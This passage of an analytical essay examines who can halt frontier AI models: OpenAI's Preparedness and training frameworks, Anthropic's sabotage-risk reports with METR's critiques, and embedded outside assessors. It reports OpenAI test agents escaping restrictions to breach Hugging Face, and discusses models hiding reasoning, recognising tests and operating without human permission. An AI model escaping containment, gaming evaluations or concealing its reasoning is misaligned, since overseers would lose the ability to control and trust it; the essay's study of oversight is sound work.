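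It is hard to know which way this distorts the picture. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while those with valuable shares or a strict confidentiality agreement may refuse. Microsoft's account comes from insiders, but they published it under their own names and their employer's, so they probably would not have reported it if a manager had told them to let the blue team win.

### Whether staff feel able to object

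A limited search found no survey of AI developers' staff on whether they feel able to object to a safety decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its whole workforce a similar question. The press has reported warnings from individual employees at AI companies, but those reports can't show how many colleagues had doubts and kept quiet.

Ratings of company policy are no substitute for interviews and surveys. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because the company promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its safety framework. Employees might not know about the promise or believe it. The framework does mention surveying employees, but about future developments in AI, such as gains in capability.

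Studies of whistleblowers have a different weakness in that they include only people who spoke up, so they can't be used to estimate how many others stayed silent. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable cases in various industries. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. This suggests that the interns and recent graduates on some of Ren's red teams are unlikely to become whistleblowers, although famous cases may favour people with senior jobs.

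*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains why an AI company's employees might hold back when an outside reviewer questions them. All employees can benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value, and they may fear that a frank answer would breach their confidentiality agreements. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what the agreements cover.

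Such a survey would be more informative if it covered actual events, unlike the nuclear regulator's question. An AI developer could ask employees whether they had doubted a safety decision in the past year, whether they told anyone and what happened next. An outside body would need to collect the answers and combine those from small teams before any manager saw them, because a manager could probably guess who wrote each answer on a red team of four interns.

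## Who may stop a model under developers' own rules

An intern who finds a serious flaw can take it only as far as her company's rules or her manager's goodwill allows. The leading AI developers publish some of these rules in safety policies, which set out how dangerous a model may become before the company has to add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that all of them included conditions for halting development and release. The developers said only that they intended to explore ways of enforcing those conditions, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders.

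OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2026, after its own AI agents broke into another company's systems. The rules show how one developer divides the power to stop a model, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may each divide it differently.

### A release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each area it defines a High level of capability, which makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical level, which creates a new kind of danger. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

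If the model with the doubtful package server were OpenAI's, staff would begin the release process by running automated tests and putting the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model proved dangerous enough, they would also write a Safeguards Report, listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. Together the reports cover much of what a safety case would. OpenAI does not specify which team writes them.

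Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of the company's safety leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It may also ask outside experts for an opinion. It makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, but it only advises on release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final release decision and accepts any remaining risk.

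OpenAI says openly that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that its members cannot "filibuster" a release. Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can remove a member who has displeased the chief executive by not reappointing her. When the group has to reach a decision, the chair makes it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't mention minority views, so two worried members could be overruled within the group before any executive heard their concerns.

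OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the four-member committee can halt a release. Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, described its power more modestly, saying that it can "request delays" until the company has taken certain precautions. He has some independence from management. He sits on the board of the non-profit foundation but not on that of the business it controls, though he may attend the business's board meetings. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware rely on his oversight. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has left the committee. But Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, so outsiders can't tell whether executives take the possibility seriously.

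Ordinary employees can report possible violations of OpenAI's framework or concerns about how it is implemented, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. They can also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. But the framework doesn't give them a right to a written reply or an appeal, or the power to delay a release while their concern is investigated.

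In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), its older framework remained the foundation. Critics can use a new requirement that the company document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and in which foreseeable circumstances that justification might no longer hold. For instance, if the justification depended on an isolated test environment, a critic could challenge it by showing that the environment was open, without arguing the whole case again. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers can propose changes to the framework. OpenAI does not mention a route of appeal or a record of objections.

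### Training runs after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about releases offers little protection against a model that does damage during testing. Most of the powers OpenAI created afterwards therefore concern research and training.

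OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that teams should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, but the paper does not explain whose view prevails if the safety team wants to stop and the research team is sure the alert is false.

The guidelines that OpenAI published in September, which cover only reinforcement learning, go further. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article by Bu Shuqing on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. Once a team has written the safety case for a training run, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research,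 the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

An assigned critic writes the dissent report and, like a red teamer but unlike a devil's advocate, is free to conclude that nothing serious is wrong. Bu's account does not specify whether this critic comes from the team that wrote the case. A critic from that team may share its blind spots and report to the same manager.

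The technology site IT之家 also describes the individual vetoes in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It adds that the research leaders in charge of a run should be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. That gives them a reason to care about safety, but they are presumably also judged on finishing the run. Of the three kinds of leader named in these accounts, only the head of safety has safety as their main job.

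Suppose each of the three leaders with a veto misses 30% of flawed runs and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, the illustrative rates used earlier. If their errors were independent, only 2.7% of flawed runs would get past all three, and at least one leader would object to 27% of sound runs. If 5% of runs were flawed, about one veto in six would be correct. Real errors will overlap much more, because all three leaders read the same safety case and the same dissent report, so the company would have fewer false alarms but miss more flaws.

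In November 2026, OpenAI built part of its approval process into software called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the system gives every research job an identity number and checks that the job still has permission to continue each time it requests output from a model. Any job that uses AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output. A researcher therefore needs an approved case before starting a job that uses agents, whereas during Columbia's flight engineers had to prove danger before anyone would act.

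Control Room can check that an approved safety case exists, but not that the case is right, so a case that wrongly described the test environment as isolated would pass. Raj's report doesn't identify who approves the cases. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that either a researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to end a job, but doesn't specify whether a researcher can end a colleague's job or only her own. If she can end a colleague's, the engineer would have the power to stop a suspicious test, but still no power over the release.

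The table places these people on the ladder of power described at the start. Its last column lists points that the two frameworks, or the press accounts of the training guidelines, leave open.

| Who | Power at OpenAI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee with a concern | Comment, which OpenAI promises to track and investigate | Whether she gets a written reply or can appeal |
| Author of a dissent report on a training run | Right to a response | Who chooses her, and whether she can take the matter higher |
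| Safety Advisory Group, on a release | Advice to the chief executive | Whether a minority's view goes on record |
| Teams that receive a serious alert | Delay | Who prevails if they disagree |
| Senior reviewers of a training run | Veto by any one of them | Whether anyone can overrule a veto |
| Chief executive or delegate, on a release | Final decision | Whether he must answer the group's objections |
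| Board | Reversal of a decision | How often it has used this power |

On paper, a single executive can stop a training run, but a release can go ahead even if the entire Safety Advisory Group objects. This difference may not last, since OpenAI was still putting the training guidelines into practice when it published them, and it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In 2025, the group was responsible for reviewing every release within the framework's scope. In its November 2026 description of the process, OpenAI writes more vaguely that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be a reduction in the group's role or just loose drafting.

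### Promises that depend on competitors, and promises that lapse

A critic has a stronger position if her company has promised in advance to stop under certain conditions, because she then needs to show only that those conditions hold. Anthropic weakened such a promise in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that February that, under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A critic at Anthropic who proves that a safeguard is inadequate may therefore also have to show that the company has such a lead, which a red team has no test for.

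*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, urges Anthropic to reverse the change and praises it for committing to third-party audits. These audits could show whether Anthropic follows its policy, but they could not restore a promise the policy no longer contains.

OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of the same kind. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. The argument for such clauses is that one company's pause achieves little if a less careful company carries on. This is a serious argument, but it weakens every critic in the industry, because each company can cite another's conduct.

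Promises can also lapse as time passes. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it announced that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The same day, it said that it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra in the meantime, but its rules in August gave little detail about what was required of a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

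Even the existence of a safety team can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's framework, published two months earlier, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The list doesn't show how many people work for that person or whether anyone acts on their advice. OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026, so the company can stop a release, but its written rules don't show which critic, if any, persuaded it to do so.

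### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Listed companies and banks already employ internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out what the job would involve at an AI developer. They build on Schuett (2024), who was among the first to argue that internal audit could cover risks that model tests miss. Schuett also foresaw difficulties with fast release schedules, scarce expertise and auditors' independence in companies dominated by their founders.

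In the 2025 proposal, a chief audit executive reports directly to the board and stays separate from the product and safety teams. The board approves the executive's work plan, so managers can't quietly remove their own departments from it. Employees who move from a safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

Her work could cover the model itself, such as by checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, interferes with releases and goes out of date as soon as someone invents a new jailbreak. She could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, or how the company makes decisions, including whether a release had the required approvals and who overrode an objection. Gomez and colleagues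 consider this audit of decisions the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date. They illustrate its weakness with Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not repaired known security holes.

The most useful audit for a critic inside the company would be an audit of decisions. An auditor could compare objections with outcomes over a year and tell the board, for example, that the chief executive had overruled the Safety Advisory Group six times and given reasons twice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The firms will examine models, training runs, monitoring and alignment tests, with access that can extend to source code and training data, but none of the tasks described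 is to check how executives treat objections.

Gomez and colleagues divide the material an auditor might see into four levels: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system designs; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs and code. Each level provides better evidence than the one before it but carries a greater risk of a leak. They favour an internal chief who hires outside specialists for particular audits and can keep the most sensitive files to herself, so the specialists have to trust her summary. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions rather than on the sensitive evidence.

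Timing is a harder problem, because high-risk areas in other industries typically get an audit once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover three releases, two of them long past. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, up to half the interval between models, which is too slow for the engineer, whose company launches in two weeks. An auditor could still find out afterwards why nobody ran the three-day test, and the finding might help the next person who has a doubt. The audit times are estimates from practice in other industries, because the proposal had not been tried at an AI developer.

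European rules make such an arrangement more likely. Many developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the Code's eighth commitment requires a company to define and document who assesses its handling of systemic risk (roughly, risk of very large-scale harm), and to have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. The assessors can be employees or an outside firm. OpenAI has given oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, though its framework does not name who will do the assessing for them. The commitment keeps the board better informed, but it does not give the assessors power to hold back a release.

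### The case for leaving the decision to one executive

A good argument for OpenAI's release arrangement is that when one person accepts the remaining risk, everyone knows who is responsible. When several people hold vetoes, each can approve a weak case believing that a colleague will catch the problem, and each can blame the others after a disaster. A reviewer whose only power is to refuse also has lopsided incentives, because people will blame her for a harmful release but will seldom notice the benefits lost when she wrongly stops one.

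Delay can be dangerous too, because a critic who can stop any change to a model can also stop a repair. Suppose criminals have found a jailbreak in a model that millions of people use, and the repair is a new version that also needs approval. If a committee withholds its decision for three weeks, the flawed version stays in service for that time. OpenAI's framework provides for an urgent review in an emergency, and its ban on filibusters lets the chief executive act if even that is too slow.

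The executive may know things that the critics don't. A specialist in network security can judge whether a test environment is sealed, but may know little about what attackers can already do with a rival's released model, or about a precaution that another team will finish next week. Someone has to combine these facts. Advisers may also hear about problems earlier. A training team that expects a reviewer to block its work has a reason to tell her as little as possible until the case looks perfect, but it can show an adviser a half-finished case and ask for help. Che and Kartik's model also suggests that a critic who must persuade someone has to find evidence, which a critic with a veto doesn't need.

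### The case for the power to stop

All of this assumes that the executive will act on good advice, which he will if he merely lacks information. But the executive in the earlier example already knew the numbers and counted only the company's losses, so another test would not have changed his decision. When critics and executives disagree about whose losses count, critics can change the outcome only if they have the authority to stop the model.

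The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. California made a related complaint when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court had ruled on the accusation. If it is true, giving the same leadership better-written advice would not do much good.

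A mistaken hold is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. The company can end a hold the next morning, but it can't take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are already on other people's computers. This argument applies to most first releases, because nobody yet depends on the new model, but not to the jailbreak, where waiting also harms people. A power limited to first releases and new training runs would therefore avoid much of the objection about emergencies.

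A veto can have an effect without being used, because a team that knows a reviewer can hold its launch has a reason to run the awkward test in advance. This makes an absence of vetoes hard to interpret. If OpenAI's board committee has never stopped a release, that may be because teams take its power seriously and fix problems beforehand, or because its power is too weak to worry anyone. Outsiders would need to know what teams changed before each review to tell which, and companies seldom publish that.

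The engineer wanted a veto that lasted only three days, and the worry that a veto makes critics lazy applies mainly to permanent ones. A veto need not weaken accountability if the chief executive or the board can overrule her in writing, because whoever signs becomes responsible for going ahead.

Bank regulators expect a critic to have enough independence as well as enough influence, and a veto provides only influence. If OpenAI made the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations binding and changed no other rules, the chief executive could no longer overrule the group's members, but he could still replace them when their one-year terms ended.

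## Published critiques by in-house reviewers and outside assessors

Developers seldom publish the criticism they receive, but in October 2025 Anthropic released a risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model with two critiques, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. METR has since reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk assessments and published its objections to both, so readers can see which ones the company acted on.

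### Two critiques of one report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, meaning harmful acts that a model carries out on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk to be very low but not quite negligible. It argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

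The report was a practice run. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was not capable enough for its policy to require such a report, so no release depended on the outcome. The critics' conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if a launch were at stake.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the in-house critique. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author explains that the Stress-Testing team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts, did its own analysis of many results and wrote what was basically a critique. The team also commented on the passages Anthropic wanted to redact. It had earlier written a report on the evidence that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold, and it later reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report. Much of its work on these reports is therefore reviewing arguments, though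 its members can also rerun the analysis.

METR had to ask for much of what the in-house team could look up. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received the full draft, the in-house team's draft critique, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind the threshold decision. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked the company to confirm or reject each one with a short explanation. These included the assumptions that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured ability in a dangerous area, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else a researcher would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could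 object.

METR also wanted to question employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs didn't differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is a weak check, especially if people with doubts are less likely to volunteer.

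METR mainly disagreed with the authors about what a model can do without writing anything down. Models such as Opus 4 reason in writing before they answer, and the authors relied partly on that text to detect bad intentions. METR accepted that a complicated plot would probably leave traces there, but thought a model might be able to hide a simple aim or recognise a test without written reasoning, so the tests might be less reassuring than the authors believed. It also criticised them for not explaining how they judged some kinds of sabotage to be too complex for the model. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. The in-house team disagreed with some of the authors' framing but endorsed the same conclusion.

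### A wrong answer and what Anthropic changed

METR's most productive question was about how much training had pressured Opus 4 to write reasoning that looks harmless. A model rewarded for such reasoning may learn to leave out the harmful parts, and anyone who reads the text for warning signs will then see fewer of them. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

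Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew how the training had worked, but the people who filled in the checklist either didn't know or hadn't made the connection. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed in a similar way. METR needed the right to ask a second question after a reassuring answer, rather than a theory of how models deceive people.

Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers led them to revise their account of the dangers substantially and supported changes in how Anthropic trains models. The company moved away from this kind of training pressure in its newer models. Anthropic's edits to the report itself were more modest, mostly clarifying the existing situation without introducing new safeguards.

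The authors did not endorse every concern in the two critiques. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Because Anthropic released the critiques alongside the report, readers can see what remained in dispute.

The exchange took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover.

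### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a sabotage report in earnest for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch, so METR's review of it could not affect the launch decision.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a faster review process than the first one. Anthropic sent its draft on 11 February, METR returned a draft critique two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original version, because it covers the report as METR received it. In 2025, METR had published only its final review and a count of the issues in an earlier draft. Publishing both reviews was an improvement, because a reviewer who helps to improve a case and then judges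 the improved version is partly judging her own work, and readers can allow for this if they can see both reviews.

METR had two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave well in them, and the report contained no thorough analysis of this. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

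METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A critic reviewing the same report before launch would have lacked that evidence, so METR's agreement in March is a poor guide to what it would have advised in January.

Private answers from Anthropic sometimes complicated METR's judgement. For example, the company told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

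### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review concerned a different danger, that a model could do research without human help and speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic ruled this out for Opus 4.6 mainly because of an internal survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

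Five of the 16 had at first answered otherwise. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then asked these five to clarify their answers and counted all five as a "no". METR objected in its earlier review that this follow-up might have pressured them. While preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly given a negative answer. Anthropic believed this person had been answering a different question, but it had counted the missing answer as a "no".

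Only the people who gave worrying answers had to explain them. The other eleven might also have misread the question, but nobody asked them. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. A company could avoid this problem by following up with everyone or with a random sample.

The survey was also too coarse, because its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand. METR advised Anthropic to let people answer with any percentage, survey more people, and drop wording about abilities "we don't expect to see".

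METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but its main finding was that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research.

### What revision removed

METR sorts its objections into three levels of severity. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR reject the main conclusion, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion. METR rated no issue critical in any of the three reviews.

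| Subject of METR's review | Before Anthropic's revisions | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the reports differ in length, some issues in the final 2025 review were new, and the last row reflects changes METR expected but had not yet seen in public. The Opus 4.6 sabotage reviews show most clearly which objections Anthropic addressed. Most of the eight objections METR removed called for a clearer or more complete argument. METR kept the objections about whether the model could recognise tests, which would take new experiments to answer.

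A developer can rewrite a paragraph in an afternoon but may need weeks to run an experiment, so a review that starts once the draft is finished will tend to improve the wording more than the evidence.

METR's three endorsements would be more informative if Anthropic had been unable to block an unfavorable review. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR said it wanted to remove in future. Suppose that 20 out of 100 reviews reject a developer's conclusion and the developer vetoes half of those. Readers would see 90 reviews, 10 of which reject the conclusion, and would underestimate how often reviewers disagree. Anthropic did provide a useful protection by letting METR announce that each review was under way, so readers could have noticed if one was never published. But a company could still have cited trade secrets to explain why a review was missing.

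### Can an in-house team question the company's strategy?

Anthropic's core strategy is to build some of the most powerful AI systems while trying to make them safe. Its in-house reviewers may find a weak test or a careless inference, but they seem unlikely to conclude that the company should stop building these systems. They stand to gain from its success, and people who reject the strategy are less likely to have taken the job.

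The record does not refute this. The Stress-Testing team endorsed the 2025 report's conclusion that Opus 4 was low-risk, and neither Anthropic's account of the review nor the lead author's mentions any challenge to the company's direction. But this is a weak test of the team's independence. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, reached the same conclusion, so the team would have endorsed it whether or not it was willing to criticize Anthropic.

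The best reply is that critics are limited more by the question they are given than by who employs them. The 2025 report assessed how likely one model was to commit sabotage, and METR's review of it did not challenge the company's strategy either. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose a broader question and reached a more worrying answer. It examined whether the AI agents that developers were using internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity at least to begin. This does not contradict METR's finding that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, since an agent could escape control briefly and do little harm. But a board that read only the reviews of Anthropic's reports would be less worried than one that also read METR's own report.

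Insiders can also be blunt about technical strategy. Anthropic's 2025 report says that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it relied on, and that the company might have to redesign many of its methods. This is a serious criticism of the company's current approach, though the report calls for better methods and not for a halt.

The objection is therefore probably right that an in-house team will leave the broader question alone. That is a reason to give the question to someone else, such as an outside assessor or the board, rather than to do without a team that can check almost everything.

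### Assessors inside the developers' offices

METR's reviewers had worked from a shared chat channel and the documents Anthropic sent them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having such reviewers work on site. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that this was the first step in his plan to slow AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the proposal.

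Six METR employees were embedded at Anthropic by 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

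Those terms resulted from a dispute. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

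Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors, with METR in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

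OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give each outside assessor a different task. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire is therefore partly a consultant helping with the product, which may make it harder for the firm to judge the result.

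OpenAI has also changed how it describes the purpose of outside assessments. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined them as assessments that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. A year later, the company wanted assessors to find failures it had not anticipated. This second purpose is closer to a critic's role and requires more freedom to choose what to examine.

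### Money, questions, publication and the right to leave

Such an assessor's independence depends largely on who pays her, who picks her questions, who decides what she may publish, and who can end the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Money | Questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Broad, covering risks, incidents and practices | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
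| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR takes no developer's money; not reported for the others | OpenAI has announced a task for each | Reports to come; approval terms not reported |

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer therefore cannot directly threaten METR's income, unlike the shuttle programme, which could threaten the funding of NASA's safety staff.

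Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. This choice is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own standards. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, with no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so a critical report from Faculty could embarrass its parent company's business partner.

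Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 and gave it up for the embedded team by October. OpenAI's terms in June were closer to Anthropic's earlier ones. METR (2026) stated at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A legal department has an obvious reason to check for trade secrets, but a communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation. If OpenAI keeps that rule for its new assessors, readers will have good reason to wonder what the assessors left out.

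Reuters mentions no minimum period for METR's stay at Anthropic, and ITPro does not say who can end OpenAI's agreements. Because both companies choose their own assessors, an assessor may be tempted to soften a difficult finding to get the next contract. A fixed term of, say, two years, with public reasons for any early departure, would make assessors harder to remove.

### What more access costs

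Reviewers with little access can still find important flaws. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did so using only published material. Outsiders could also see half of the problem with Anthropic's survey, because the company had published that five people first gave a worrying answer. They could not have known that one of the five never changed that answer, or that Opus 4's training had put pressure on its written reasoning. An outsider can test whether a conclusion follows from the stated facts, but often needs access to find out whether those facts are true.

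Greater access brings more secrecy. METR's embedded team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. Anthropic generally withholds model architecture from assessors because they may also work for its competitors. Private evidence can also settle a dispute for the assessor without informing the public. METR dropped three objections to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after private correspondence with Anthropic, and in some cases readers have to trust that the explanation was good.

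An assessor can also come to depend on access. METR does not need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's systems and staff. A harsh report might lead the company to answer questions more slowly or to invite somebody else next time. Daily contact adds a milder pressure, because six people who share an office with the staff they assess will make friends there. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its review of the research survey was quite critical.

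Anthropic compares METR's presence in its offices to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who work for a government that can impose penalties, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. According to Tom's Hardware, some critics see the same conflicts of interest as in private accounting and think only state regulation would be adequate.

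A developer can divide the review between two groups instead of finding one assessor with both full access and full independence. An embedded team can establish the facts and publish as many of them as possible, and a group with no contract can then criticise the argument built on them. The second group depends on the first publishing enough, so the right to report facts matters even more than the right to publish an opinion about the overall risk.

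### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The companies' main shared promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI cited its promise of independent assessments under it when announcing its November agreements. But a signatory that disagrees with its auditor can look for a more agreeable one, and "an external auditor" could mean anything from six people with employee-level access to a firm that reads a summary once a year.

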